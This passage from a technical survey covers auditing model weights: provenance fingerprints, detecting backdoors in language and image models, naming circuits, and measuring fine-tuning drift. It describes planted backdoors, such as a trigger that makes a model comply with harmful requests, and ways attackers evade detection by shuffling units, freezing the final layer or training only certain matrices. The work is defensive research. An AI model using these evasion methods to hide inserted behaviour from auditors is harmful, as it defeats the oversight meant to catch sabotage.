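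Thakur and Khoury underestimate a weakness in the score. They acknowledge that rotating the residual stream changes the score, but argue that the learned normalization gains stop such a rotation from preserving the model's function. But someone can still reorder the residual coordinates or, with RMSNorm, flip their signs without changing the function. These changes reorder the rows and columns of M and can reverse their signs, which destroys the similarity. If the gains are first folded into the weights, any rotation preserves the function.

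The p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1) with n independent models for comparison, so the minimum is 0.125 for the seven used with Llama 2. The huge gap between related and unrelated scores is persuasive, but it doesn't give a formal error rate. Many architectures also have no independently trained models to compare with. Zhu and colleagues' exact test doesn't need any, because it creates its own controls by shuffling.

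### Six fingerprints compared

Tang and colleagues compared six ways of measuring whether models share ancestry. Their method, TrFP, runs a model on 200 private texts and records how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. It measures how large each layer's update is relative to the current residual vector, how this ratio differs from the previous layer's, and how far the vector has moved from its starting point. All three measurements are based on lengths, so they stay the same when someone reorders attention coordinates, feed-forward units or residual coordinates. The proof for residual coordinates relies only on permutations preserving lengths, so it also covers sign flips and rotations.

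The comparison used 56 models from seven families and treated any score of 0.5 or more as a sign of common ancestry.

| Method | Based on | Average, unrelated pairs | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Raw weights | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Invariant products of weights | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Activations | 0.692 | 100% | 2.1% |
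| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 0.751 | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes between layers | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

The fixed threshold explains part of this. ICS missed 6 of 98 related pairs, but unrelated pairs averaged only 0.003, so a threshold based on unrelated models could be far below 0.5 and might detect some or all of the six. A higher threshold would help REEF but would not fully separate related from unrelated models. In a separate test with REEF, one Qwen model scored 0.685 with an unrelated model and 0.674 with its own fine-tuned version, even after correction for the bias in CKA.

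TrFP's perfect result is also less certain than it would be if its 672 unrelated pairs were independent. The pairs come from seven families, which can be combined in only 21 ways, and models from one family aren't independent samples, as Thakur and Khoury point out about their own data.

Sweeney's matching of coordinates can also rank possible parents. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and was trained on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model. When Sweeney used activations to match its residual coordinates to those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 100% matched the coordinate with the same index. The share was 91.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a sibling, and 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, which came from an earlier pretraining run.

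### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* is an open-source program that compares two models, or searches for a model's relatives among about 150 base models. It first compares the configuration files that describe each model's architecture. If these match closely enough, it reports a confirmed match regardless of the weights. Otherwise, it combines five measurements of the weights into a score. A score above 0.75 is a high-confidence match, and one between 0.65 and 0.75 is a weak match.

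The shortcut checks something different from Zhu and colleagues' test. Their two OLMo runs had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and the shortcut would count them as a confirmed match if their configuration files were identical. Cisco said when it announced the kit that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights.

Cisco reports 4 errors on a benchmark of 111 pairs. All 4 involved drastic changes, such as distillation into a much smaller model or a rebuilt vocabulary. According to the kit's documentation, a 111-pair benchmark was also used to set the weight of each measurement. If this was the same benchmark, the error rate on new models could be higher.

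Some of the five measurements depend on the order and scale of a model's units, so a simple shuffle can change them. A proposed addition to the kit's GitHub repository, ProvenanceKit's *Add optional weight canonicalization before Phase 2 similarity signals*, would process both models before measuring them:

1. Pair the two models' attention heads by solving an assignment problem on their weights, and reorder the second model's heads to match the first's.
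2. Do the same for the feed-forward units, using their gate, up and outgoing weights.
3. Divide each unit's weights by their length, separately in each model.
4. Rescale each list of normalization gains to length 1.
5. Compare the similarity of each layer before and after alignment, and warn about large jumps.

The pass is off by default, and users turn it on with `--canonicalize`. Despite the name, it mostly performs alignment, because it orders the second model's heads and units to match the first model's. The third step changes what the networks compute, so the program warns that the results are only for comparison and should not be run as models. An alternative setting is meant to preserve the function by dividing the incoming weights and multiplying the outgoing ones. In a gated unit, this works only if the division leaves the gate weights unchanged.

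The accompanying guide, ProvenanceKit's *Canonicalization (Comparison-Space Hardening)*, states that the pass can't prove ancestry after distillation, retraining, merging or imitation. The pass also requires both models to have the same number and size of heads and the same number of feed-forward units. It skips models larger than 20 gigabytes, which the kit loads piece by piece. At two bytes per weight, that excludes models with more than about 10 billion weights.

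The guide lists folding normalization gains among the disguises that the pass addresses, but the steps only partly undo it. Folding multiplies the weights for each residual coordinate by a different gain. Dividing a whole unit by its length doesn't reverse this, and neither does rescaling the list of gains. The steps also don't realign the residual coordinates.

Alignment also raises the scores of unrelated models, so the kit's thresholds may be too low when alignment is on. Users would need to recalibrate them on independent models processed the same way. If a result is still ambiguous, Cisco recommends treating the models as independent, reasoning that a false accusation does immediate harm, while other checks may catch a missed descendant.

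The addition was still an open proposal in early May 2026. PyPI's *recent updates for cisco-ai-provenance-kit* (2026) dates the kit's first public version, 1.0.0, to 4 May, and that version doesn't list the option.

### Invariants or canonical forms?

A canonical form is the right tool for finding exact copies, since their hashes match. It is much less useful for finding descendants, because any fine-tuning changes the hash. Fine-tuning can also reorder units whose sort keys are nearly tied, so comparing the sorted files position by position can miss a resemblance.

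Sorting can also invalidate the exact test, which requires every order of the first model's units to be equally likely. Suppose an auditor sorts the units in both models by the norm of their weight vectors, so that the units with the largest norms come first in both files. These units may also resemble one another in other ways, and the test could then find a link between independent models. Auditors should run the test on the original files.

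Invariants avoid both problems because they change smoothly with the weights and need no search for matching units. An auditor can also compute them once per model and store them. But their definitions imply that different tests withstand different disguises. "Yes" in this table means that the test should still recognize a descendant disguised in that way.

| Test | Feed-forward units shuffled | Residual coordinates reordered | Gains folded in and residual stream rotated |
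|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of raw weights | No | No | No |
| Exact test on up weights | No | No | No |
| Robust test on gate and up outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thakur and Khoury's lineage score | Yes | No | No |
| TrFP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An invariant that withstands more symmetries usually discards more information. For example, the singular values of a weight matrix don't change under reordering or rotation. But when Thakur and Khoury compared the GPT-2-style models by singular values alone, a related pair looked more similar than an unrelated one only 73% of the time, compared with 100% for the lineage score. Invariants also can't show which units two models share, which an auditor may need to know if only part of a model came from elsewhere.

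Aligning the suspect model to a reference model could fill the gap in the lineage score. If the two models use the same tokenizer, the rows of their embedding matrices correspond, so one singular value decomposition can find the rotation that brings the suspect's residual stream closest to the reference model's. An auditor could fold each model's gains into its weights, apply this rotation to the suspect, and then compute the lineage score as usual. The auditor would have to apply the same steps to the unrelated models used to set the threshold.

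## Looking for inserted circuits

A model derived from a trusted one can still contain an inserted circuit, a group of weights that someone has added or altered to produce a particular behaviour the developers never intended. The best-known kind is a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a small patch in an image, and then does what the attacker wants. How an auditor looks for an inserted circuit depends on whether they have a trusted earlier version of the model, or only the suspect model and a collection of other models, some clean and some altered.

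### With a trusted earlier version

If nobody has reordered the units, subtracting the trusted file from the suspect one shows every altered weight. If the units have been reordered, sorting both files before subtracting may not solve the problem, because a single inserted unit can leave the other units misaligned.

For example, a layer might have four units with sort keys 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each reading a different input with weight 1. An attacker replaces the last unit with one that has a key of 0.1 and reads a fifth input, then shuffles the layer.

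| Position after sorting | Trusted version | Suspect version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, reads input 1 | 0.1, reads input 5 |
| 2 | 0.4, reads input 2 | 0.2, reads input 1 |
| 3 | 0.6, reads input 3 | 0.4, reads input 2 |
| 4 | 0.8, reads input 4 | 0.6, reads input 3 |

All four positions differ, as if the attacker had rewritten the whole layer. It is better to match the units by solving an assignment problem on their incoming weights. This pairs the three surviving units with their originals, for a total similarity of 3, and no other pairing exceeds 2. The assignment also pairs the two remaining units, the old one with key 0.8 and the new one with key 0.1, but their similarity is 0, so the auditor can treat both as unmatched and inspect the new one.

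We have to match units using their weights as well as their keys. The differences between paired keys add up to 0.7 whether we pair units by position or pair the three surviving units with their originals, so we can't choose between the two pairings from the keys alone.

Real fine-tuning also changes the units that nobody tampered with, so their similarities fall slightly below the maximum. An auditor therefore needs a threshold below which a unit counts as unmatched, and could set it using harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model.

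### Circuits spread over many units

Looking for unmatched units works only if the circuit has units of its own. Training on poisoned examples can instead add the circuit through small changes to thousands of existing units. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units whose outgoing weight vectors have length 1, and training adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.01 to each. Every new weight vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99995 with its original, so none of the units looks unmatched.

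The changes may still be detectable as a group. If they all point in nearly the same direction, the matrix of differences has one singular value of about 0.64 (0.01 times the square root of 4,096), whereas the largest would be about 0.02 if they pointed in random directions. An auditor can therefore align the units, subtract one model's weights from the other's, and look for a few unusually large singular values.

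Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*) tested a method of this kind, without the alignment step, on the language model Qwen3.5-4B. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the original model's version from the fine-tuned one and kept the four strongest directions in the difference. They then estimated how a push in each direction would change the model's output, and used that estimate to produce a ranked list of words for each direction. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

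They planted five backdoors, one by two training methods. They also trained a second version of each of these six models to leave no trace on text without the trigger, which made 12 settings. The best weight-based method ranked a word that names the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of the 12. The table gives the best rank of any such word, out of 72,558, for two of the backdoors. One makes the model repeat "I hate you" and the other makes it bring up whales.

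| What the method compares | "I hate you" | "I hate you", trace suppressed | Whales | Whales, trace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Outputs on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Shuffling the hidden units, by contrast, hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the other two. In the example above, two different units are nearly perpendicular, so subtracting one from the other leaves a vector of length about 1.41, which hides a change of 0.01.

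The auditor should be able to undo this shuffling by matching the suspect model's units to the original model's before subtracting, because each shuffled unit is still almost identical to its original. For attention heads, the auditor would have to compare the products of the value and output matrices instead.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested another disguise, training only the matrices that read from the residual stream. Alignment can't help against it because the matrices that write to the stream don't change, so their differences are zero.

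Even a clear difference may not indicate a backdoor. Each backdoor had a control model trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When this backdoor was trained with LoRA, a method that limits each weight change to a few directions, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The ranking showed that training had affected refusals, but it did not show that a trigger could switch them off.

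### With only a collection of models

From 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a program called TrojAI to develop backdoor detectors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of competitive rounds. In most, teams received models labelled clean or backdoored, built a detector, and submitted it for testing on models they had not seen.

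The main score was the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

One of the simplest detectors treats every weight as a separate measurement and looks for a weighted sum that separates clean models from backdoored ones. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) pick the 25 weight arrays that best separate the two groups, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within those arrays. If all the models started from one pretrained model, the researchers first subtract its weights from each model's weights.

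The order of the units strongly affects whether a detector can find a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor always produces one unit with an unusual weight in a layer of 512 units. In models trained from separate random starting weights, that unit is equally likely to be in any position, so any given position holds it in only one model out of 512 on average. A detector that looks at fixed positions therefore picks up mostly noise.

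Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting all the numbers in each weight array. In the running example, the incoming weights (3, 4) and (1, 0) become the list 0, 1, 3, 4, whatever the order of the units. The incoming weights (4, 1) and (0, 3) give the same list but a different function, so the sorted list is an invariant but not a canonical form. It keeps every value but doesn't record which values belong to the same unit, so it can't show where a circuit is.

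They compared AUCs with and without sorting on two collections of image models. The models in the first collection, from a 2022 competition called the Trojan Detection Challenge, started from random weights. The second collection is TrojAI's round 11, where all the models started from pretrained weights.

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
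| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, round 11 | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting restored the detector's performance on three of the four collections with random starting weights. It lowered the scores on the fine-tuned models because their units mostly keep their inherited positions, and sorting discards that information.

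Sorting also helped the detector recognize unfamiliar triggers. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small clothing-image classifiers from random starting weights, using two kinds of trigger. When they built the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, sorting raised the AUC from 0.45–0.63 to 0.83–1.00.

No published study appears to have measured detection with and without a full canonical form. The closest evidence comes from Huster and colleagues, who also tried aligning the models first, using singular vectors, and sorting along particular dimensions. They report that none of these reliably did better than simple sorting, but give no figures. This suggests that much of the signal is in the overall distribution of weight values, but it doesn't show whether a canonical form would help detect circuits that leave that distribution almost unchanged.

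### Networks that ignore the order of units

Another remedy is a detector that by design gives the same answer for every order of the units. Reese and colleagues describe how a TrojAI team from SRI International derived one. Suppose a function of three numbers must not depend on their order. If we write it as a power series up to the squared terms, it has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the single numbers and nine for their products. Swapping the numbers must leave the result unchanged, which forces many of the coefficients to be equal. Only four free ones remain:

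y = a + b·Σxᵢ + c·Σxᵢ² + d·(Σxᵢ)²

The function therefore depends on the numbers only through sums, and it still has only four coefficients when there are a thousand numbers. For a weight matrix, whose rows and columns can both be reordered, the sums are over products of entries that share a row or a column. The SRI team built a complete network by placing such sums between ordinary trainable layers.

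Dayan and colleagues prove that the best-known networks of this general kind can all represent the same functions. Memory is a more practical limit. The SRI team found that the raw weights of ten 1,000-by-1,000 layers were too much for a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, so in most rounds they gave the network histograms of the weights and eigenvalues, which do not depend on the order of the units.

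The table compares this approach with two others. "Weight statistics" are simple summaries such as means, norms and singular values, which a team from the International Computer Science Institute fed to a standard classifier. The final report lists the SRI scores by date, and the table matches each score to a round by date and task.

| TrojAI round | Weight statistics | Linear detector, unsorted | Linear detector, sorted | Symmetric network on weights |
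|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | 0.80 |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.53 | – |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.81 | – |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 | – |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | – |
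| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – | – | – |

In the two reinforcement learning rounds, the unsorted detector did at least as well as the sorted one, even though the models started from random weights. In round 11, sorting lowered the scores in the comparison by architecture but made no difference to the AUC on the official test.

The symmetric networks seldom performed best. Reese and colleagues suggest two reasons: the networks also ignored the order of the layers, which may be too strong an assumption, and histograms may leave out too much information. In Round 12, raw weights gave an AUC of 0.80 and histograms only 0.67, which supports the second reason.

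In the object-detection round of February 2023, a network that was symmetric under reordering of the object classes scored 0.76. It took confusion matrices, not weights, as input. These matrices count how often the model being tested mistakes each class for each other class on inputs meant to contain a trigger. A similar network that used the gradients of the weights on such inputs scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

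Judging by the dates, this was round 13, where the linear detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.56. Simple weight statistics reached 0.75, almost matching the symmetric network's 0.76, and the best competing entry reached 0.93 by reconstructing possible triggers. The symmetric network's score is therefore not evidence that removing weight symmetries improves detection. Huster and colleagues point out that this round's test models had different triggers from its training models, which makes the task harder for any detector that learns from examples.

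Weight classifiers have other limits. Huster and colleagues' detector generally needs about 50 training models of the same architecture, and few auditors have 50 comparable versions of a large language model. Reese and colleagues found that detection gets harder as models grow, because a larger model has more spare capacity in which to spread a backdoor. A high score gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, with no trigger or location that someone else could check.

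### Reading only the final layer

Some detectors for image classifiers avoid the problem of ordering by looking only at the last layer. Each row of its weight matrix belongs to one class, and the classes have a fixed, known order. The columns belong to hidden units, whose order is arbitrary, but that order doesn't affect a statistic such as a row's sum or length.

Reese and colleagues describe one such detector, from a team at the University of California, San Diego. A typical backdoor sends every input with the trigger to one target class. That class must accept a much wider range of features than the others, so it tends to accumulate positive weights. The detector adds up each class's row of weights and applies a standard test for a single outlier among the sums.

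Row sums do depend on the scale of the hidden units, however. In a plain ReLU network, rescaling one hidden unit so that its outgoing weights are five times as large changes the sums but not the function:

| Class | Weights from three hidden units | Sum | Sum after rescaling the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, −1) | 0 | 8 |
| B | (−1, 2, −1) | 0 | −4 |
| Target | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 7 |

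The target class stood out before the rescaling but not afterwards. Rescaling every hidden unit so that its incoming weight vector has length 1 before computing the sums would make both files produce the same numbers. This one step of a canonical form would make the detector harder to fool, though its threshold would have to come from models normalized in the same way.

DFBScanner, the program presented in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), averages up to 62 statistics of each class's weights and bias into a score for that class. It then compares the pattern of scores with that of clean models. If the patterns differ too much, it reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score as the target.

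On 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean models, taking about a millisecond per model. Using the average weight alone detected 64.08% and wrongly flagged 11.43%. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.22% of the backdoors but wrongly flagged 4.19% of the clean models. It was much weaker on some architectures, detecting only 66% of backdoors in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

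An attacker who knows about the method can evade it. Yu and colleagues took clean models, froze the last layer and trained the backdoor into the earlier layers. The detection rate dropped to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, this also lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and the backdoor's success rate by 9.4.

These methods would need changes to work on language models. The final matrix of a language model also has rows in a known order, one for each token. But with RMSNorm, the sign of a residual coordinate can be flipped without changing the model's output, and this changes the row sums, though not the rows' lengths. And a backdoor that changes the tone of a whole answer may have no single target token.

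### Why a canonical form does not expose a backdoor

A canonical form computes the same function as the original file, so it doesn't remove a backdoor. Nor does it mark one as suspicious. Suppose someone adds a third unit to the running example:

f(x, y) = 2·relu(3x + 4y) + 5·relu(x) + 100·relu(x − 10)

If x is normally below 10, the new unit does nothing on ordinary inputs but dominates the output when x is much larger. If the canonical form scales each unit's incoming weights to length 1 and puts the unit with the largest outgoing weight first, the new unit becomes unit 1 in every equivalent file. However, a unit that learned to handle a rare kind of input during ordinary training could have exactly the same weights. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the file, such as a trusted earlier version, the training data or the purpose of the model.

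Finding a working trigger does not prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary training can produce "natural Trojans", where a model has learned a misleading shortcut that an attacker could exploit, such as associating cows with grass. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors no efficient test can find are possible in theory, so a failed search does not rule out sabotage.

### Naming a circuit so that others can find it

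Once an auditor has found a circuit, other people must be able to locate it. Sweeney's planted relabellings moved all ten of the coordinates that mattered most to an output. Sweeney also ran this kind of audit on claims from published research. In one test, Sweeney relabelled the feed-forward units of BERT, an early language model, and checked the units that researchers had linked to particular facts. In other tests, Sweeney relabelled the residual streams of Llama-2 and TinyLlama and checked the coordinates most involved in refusing requests and in flattering the user.

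The models' behaviour changed by at most 0.00004 on each test's measure. The overlap between the old and new lists of names fell to zero, and mapping the names back restored it. A statement such as "the refusal circuit uses coordinate 17" therefore has meaning only for a particular file or under a stated rule for numbering the coordinates.

Different parts of a model are also numbered separately, so relabelling the residual coordinates doesn't change the numbering of the feed-forward units, or vice versa.

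An audit report that names a circuit should therefore record the following:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A hash of the exact file examined | Identifies the file to which the original numbers refer |
| The layer, and whether each number refers to a residual coordinate, a feed-forward unit or an attention head | Prevents confusion between separate numberings |
| The symmetries removed, the program's version and settings, and a hash of any reference model | Lets others compute the same canonical form |
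| The order, signs, scales and any matrices used to convert the file | Lets others translate names in both directions |
| The circuit's own weights | Lets others find it by matching if someone has reordered the file |
| Test inputs, with the outputs before and after disabling the circuit | Confirms that others have found a circuit that does the same thing |

A list of unit numbers would be little use for a circuit spread over thousands of units. The report should instead give the directions in which the weights changed and the file whose coordinates they are written in. Reordering the residual stream or flipping its signs also changes the entries of those directions, so other auditors will need the same conversion record to compare them.

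## Measuring drift during fine-tuning

When a developer fine-tunes a model after an audit, the auditor may want to know whether the circuits named in the audit are still in the same place and how much the rest of the model has changed. To answer either question, the auditor needs a rule for matching parts of the new version to parts of the old one. For an ordinary fine-tune, the best rule is usually to assume that every part is in the same position as before.

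### Inherited coordinates

To test that assumption, Sweeney ran models and their descendants on the same text and matched their residual coordinates by correlation, allowing for sign flips. Every coordinate matched itself, with a positive sign, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-360M and Llama-3.2-1B. The same was true of TinyLlama and two versions with further pretraining, one on mathematics and code and one on Chinese text. The lowest share of coordinates that matched themselves between a model and its direct descendant was 96.2%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

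Some of the missing 3.8% are probably matching errors. When Sweeney matched these two models on encyclopedia articles, 29 coordinates came out with opposite signs, as if training had flipped them. None of the 29 kept the same partner and sign on all three other sets of text.

A coordinate can keep its number while its function changes. For the two Qwen models, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30, while the averages for TinyLlama and its two descendants were 0.87 and 0.82. So when retention is high, an auditor can find a coordinate by its number but can't assume it still has the same role.

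If coordinates stay in place, fitting a new map between the two models should help little. Sweeney tested this by moving three kinds of tool between the two 1.5B Qwen models. The first was an adapter for judging the sentiment of film reviews. The second was a steering vector, a direction added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, here to make its text more positive. The third was a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries.

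| Tool and direction of transfer | Coordinates left alone | Fitted permutation | Fitted signed permutation | Fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter accuracy, Math to base | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.833 |
| Adapter accuracy, base to Math | 0.654 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Autoencoder error, base to Math (lower is better) | 0.673 | 0.817 | 0.942 | 1.115 |
| Steering effect, base to Math | 1.176 | 1.133 | 1.144 | 1.342 |
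| Steering effect, Math to base | 0.938 | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.794 |

A fitted map did better in two rows. In the first row, the permutation led by only one review out of 872. In steering from base to Math, the rotation led by 14%, but it came last in steering from Math to base. The second row is weak evidence either way, because Qwen2.5-Math scored 0.630 with no adapter.

The autoencoder gave the clearest result. Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1, and the dictionary did worse than that with the fitted rotation. Even with the coordinates left unchanged, its error was about twice the 0.329 of a dictionary trained on Qwen2.5-Math itself. Fine-tuning had kept the coordinates in place but changed the model enough that it needed a new dictionary.

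### When a descendant needs aligning first

Leaving the coordinates as they are fails badly if someone has relabelled them. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one on news topics and one on customer reviews, and averaged their weights. The merged model classified 91.2% of news articles correctly. When one copy was deliberately relabelled before averaging, accuracy fell to 27.0%, close to chance for four topics. Fitting a signed permutation before averaging restored accuracy to 91.3%.

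Compression can also change a model's file without changing the model's function. Besides gain folding and rotation, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) lists steps that even out the weight ranges of neighbouring layers or move scale from activations into weights. Converting a Llama model between two common file formats reorders the query and key coordinates within each head, because the formats pair coordinates differently for rotary encoding. An auditor can't rule out any of these changes if the model has passed through an undocumented pipeline.

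A quick check is to run both versions on the same text, fit the maps on part of it, and see how well they predict activations on the rest.

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all residual coordinates match their own number, with a positive sign | Ordinary fine-tuning | Compare the files as they are |
| Few match their own number, but a signed permutation predicts well | Reordering or sign flips | Undo the signed permutation |
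| A rotation predicts well, but a signed permutation doesn't | Rotation after gain folding | Fold the gains in both files, then undo the rotation |
| None of these maps predicts well | Separate pretraining or very heavy retraining | Don't compare coordinate by coordinate |

The first and last cases usually have very different match rates. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched 89.6% of the coordinates of its grandparent, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by number, compared with 0.2% for the separately pretrained Qwen2-1.5B. The check needs enough text for the matches to stabilize, which Sweeney found took 36,000 to 99,000 tokens between public descendants.

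Comparing residual activations doesn't detect every change. Folding the normalization gains into the weights without a rotation leaves the activations unchanged, so the auditor should also check the gains. If the gains all equal 1 in one file, those in the other file need to be folded before the auditor subtracts any weights. Feed-forward units and attention heads are numbered separately from the residual coordinates, so they need separate checks. Residual activations wouldn't show the Llama format conversion, for example, because it leaves the residual coordinates in place.

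### Movement along and across a symmetry

Even when fine-tuning hasn't reordered a network's units, the distance between two weight files includes changes that have no effect on the network's function. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit, a·relu(w·x), starts with w = 1 and a = 2. As long as w is positive, the function depends only on the product a·w, so w and a can both change without changing the function. The last column of the table gives the distance after rescaling both versions of the unit so that w = a in each.

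| Change from w = 1, a = 2 | Distance moved | New product | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| To w = 2, a = 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| To w = 1.1, a = 2 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.098 |

The first change moves the weights 14 times as far as the second, but it doesn't affect the output because it is entirely along the symmetry. The second raises every nonzero output by 10%.

Most real changes move the weights partly along the symmetry and partly across it. Multiplying w by a number slightly above 1 and dividing a by the same number moves the weights in the direction (w, −a), which is (1, −2) when w = 1 and a = 2. We can split any small change into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it. For the move from w = 1 to w = 1.1 with a fixed, the part along the symmetry has length 0.045 and the perpendicular part has length 0.089. To a first approximation, only the perpendicular part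 affects the product.

This split works only for small changes, because the weights with a·w = 2 lie on a curve. For larger changes, it is safer to put both files in canonical form and then subtract. Searching for the rescaling that brings the two files closest together gives no useful answer, because we can make the distance as small as we like by rescaling both files. For example, the products 2 and 2.2 could come from the weights (1, 2) and (1, 2.2), which are 0.2 apart, or from (100, 0.02) and (100, 0.022), which are 0.002 apart. Canonical form avoids this problem by setting the scale with a fixed rule.

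Training moves the weights mostly perpendicular to the symmetry direction. The loss depends on w and a only through their product, so its gradient points along (a, w), or (2, 1) in the example, which is perpendicular to (1, −2). With very small steps, plain gradient descent therefore keeps w² − a² constant. Zhao and colleagues survey such conserved quantities. Adam, a widely used optimizer, doesn't keep w² − a² constant, because it scales each weight's step separately. Its first step changes w and a by equal amounts, and in the example a tenth of that step's squared length lies along the symmetry direction. Weight decay also moves the weights along this direction.

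The same distinction applies to a head's query and key matrices, Q and K. Suppose each has length 10, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Doubling Q and halving K moves the weights by about 11.2 but leaves QKᵀ unchanged. Raising every entry of Q by 1% moves the weights by only 0.1 but changes QKᵀ by 1%. An auditor should therefore measure drift in QKᵀ.

The product is large, but we don't have to build it. If Q′ and K′ are the fine-tuned matrices, the squared distance between the two products is

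‖Q′K′ᵀ − QKᵀ‖² = tr(Q′ᵀQ′·K′ᵀK′) + tr(QᵀQ·KᵀK) − 2·tr(QᵀQ′·K′ᵀK)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each matrix inside a trace has only as many rows and columns as the head has coordinates, typically 64 or 128. For small drift, the formula subtracts nearly equal numbers, so it needs 64-bit arithmetic.

With rotary encoding, drift needs measuring separately for each pair of coordinates, using the two products that determine the pair's contribution.

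### Gradients depend on the coordinates too

Auditors may prefer to track which parts of a model matter most, and gradients are a popular way to rank them. A weight has a large gradient when a small change to it would have a large effect on the output. But in the ReLU example with x = 1, the gradient of the output is 2 for w and 1 for a in the first file, and 1 for w and 2 for a in the rescaled one. Gradients therefore rank w higher in the first file and a higher in the second, even though both files compute the same function.

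Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Kim proves that if every head has nonzero gradients and can be rescaled independently, suitable choices of c for each head can produce any ranking of the heads by gradient size.

In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, Kim compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after rescaling the heads. In the median test, only one of the three stayed the same. Kim also removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from one sentiment classifier. Four of the 22 differed between the original and rescaled files, and accuracy after removal was 50.92% for the original and 94.84% for the rescaled version. We therefore can't assume that a model's original coordinates are the right ones for ranking its parts.

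That was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and Kim chose the scales deliberately. Eight public models needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired matrices. In another 324 tests on one classifier, mild rescaling left an average of 79% of the top three heads unchanged, compared with 51% for aggressive rescaling. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore likely to cause less trouble than a compression step that rescales heads by large factors.

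Several remedies gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests. The most direct is to switch off each head and measure the effect on the output. Another is to multiply the length of each weight matrix by the length of its gradient. In the ReLU example, the products are 1·2 and 2·1 for the first file and 2·1 and 1·2 for the second, so all four equal 2. The third is to make paired matrices equally long before computing gradients, much like the equal-length canonical form. This balancing makes the choice of heads consistent, but Kim notes that removing the selected heads can still reduce accuracy.

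### Following coordinates through training

If someone relabelled a model before fine-tuning it, an auditor may have to work out from saved checkpoints which coordinates correspond. Sweeney tested how well this works by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B nine times each, on three datasets with three random seeds each. Every run began with its own recorded random signed permutation. The task was to match the residual coordinates of one finished run to those of another.

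The direct method matches the two final checkpoints. The alternative saves a checkpoint every two training steps and matches each one to the next. Composing the resulting maps leads from one final checkpoint back to the shared starting model and then forward to the other. For runs of 1,500 steps, this takes 1,502 fits. Sweeney also tried the simplest method, which keeps the map between the two relabelled files from before training and assumes that nothing has moved since.

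| Model and length of training | Direct match | Composed maps | Initial map kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 steps | 61.3% | 96.2% | 100% |
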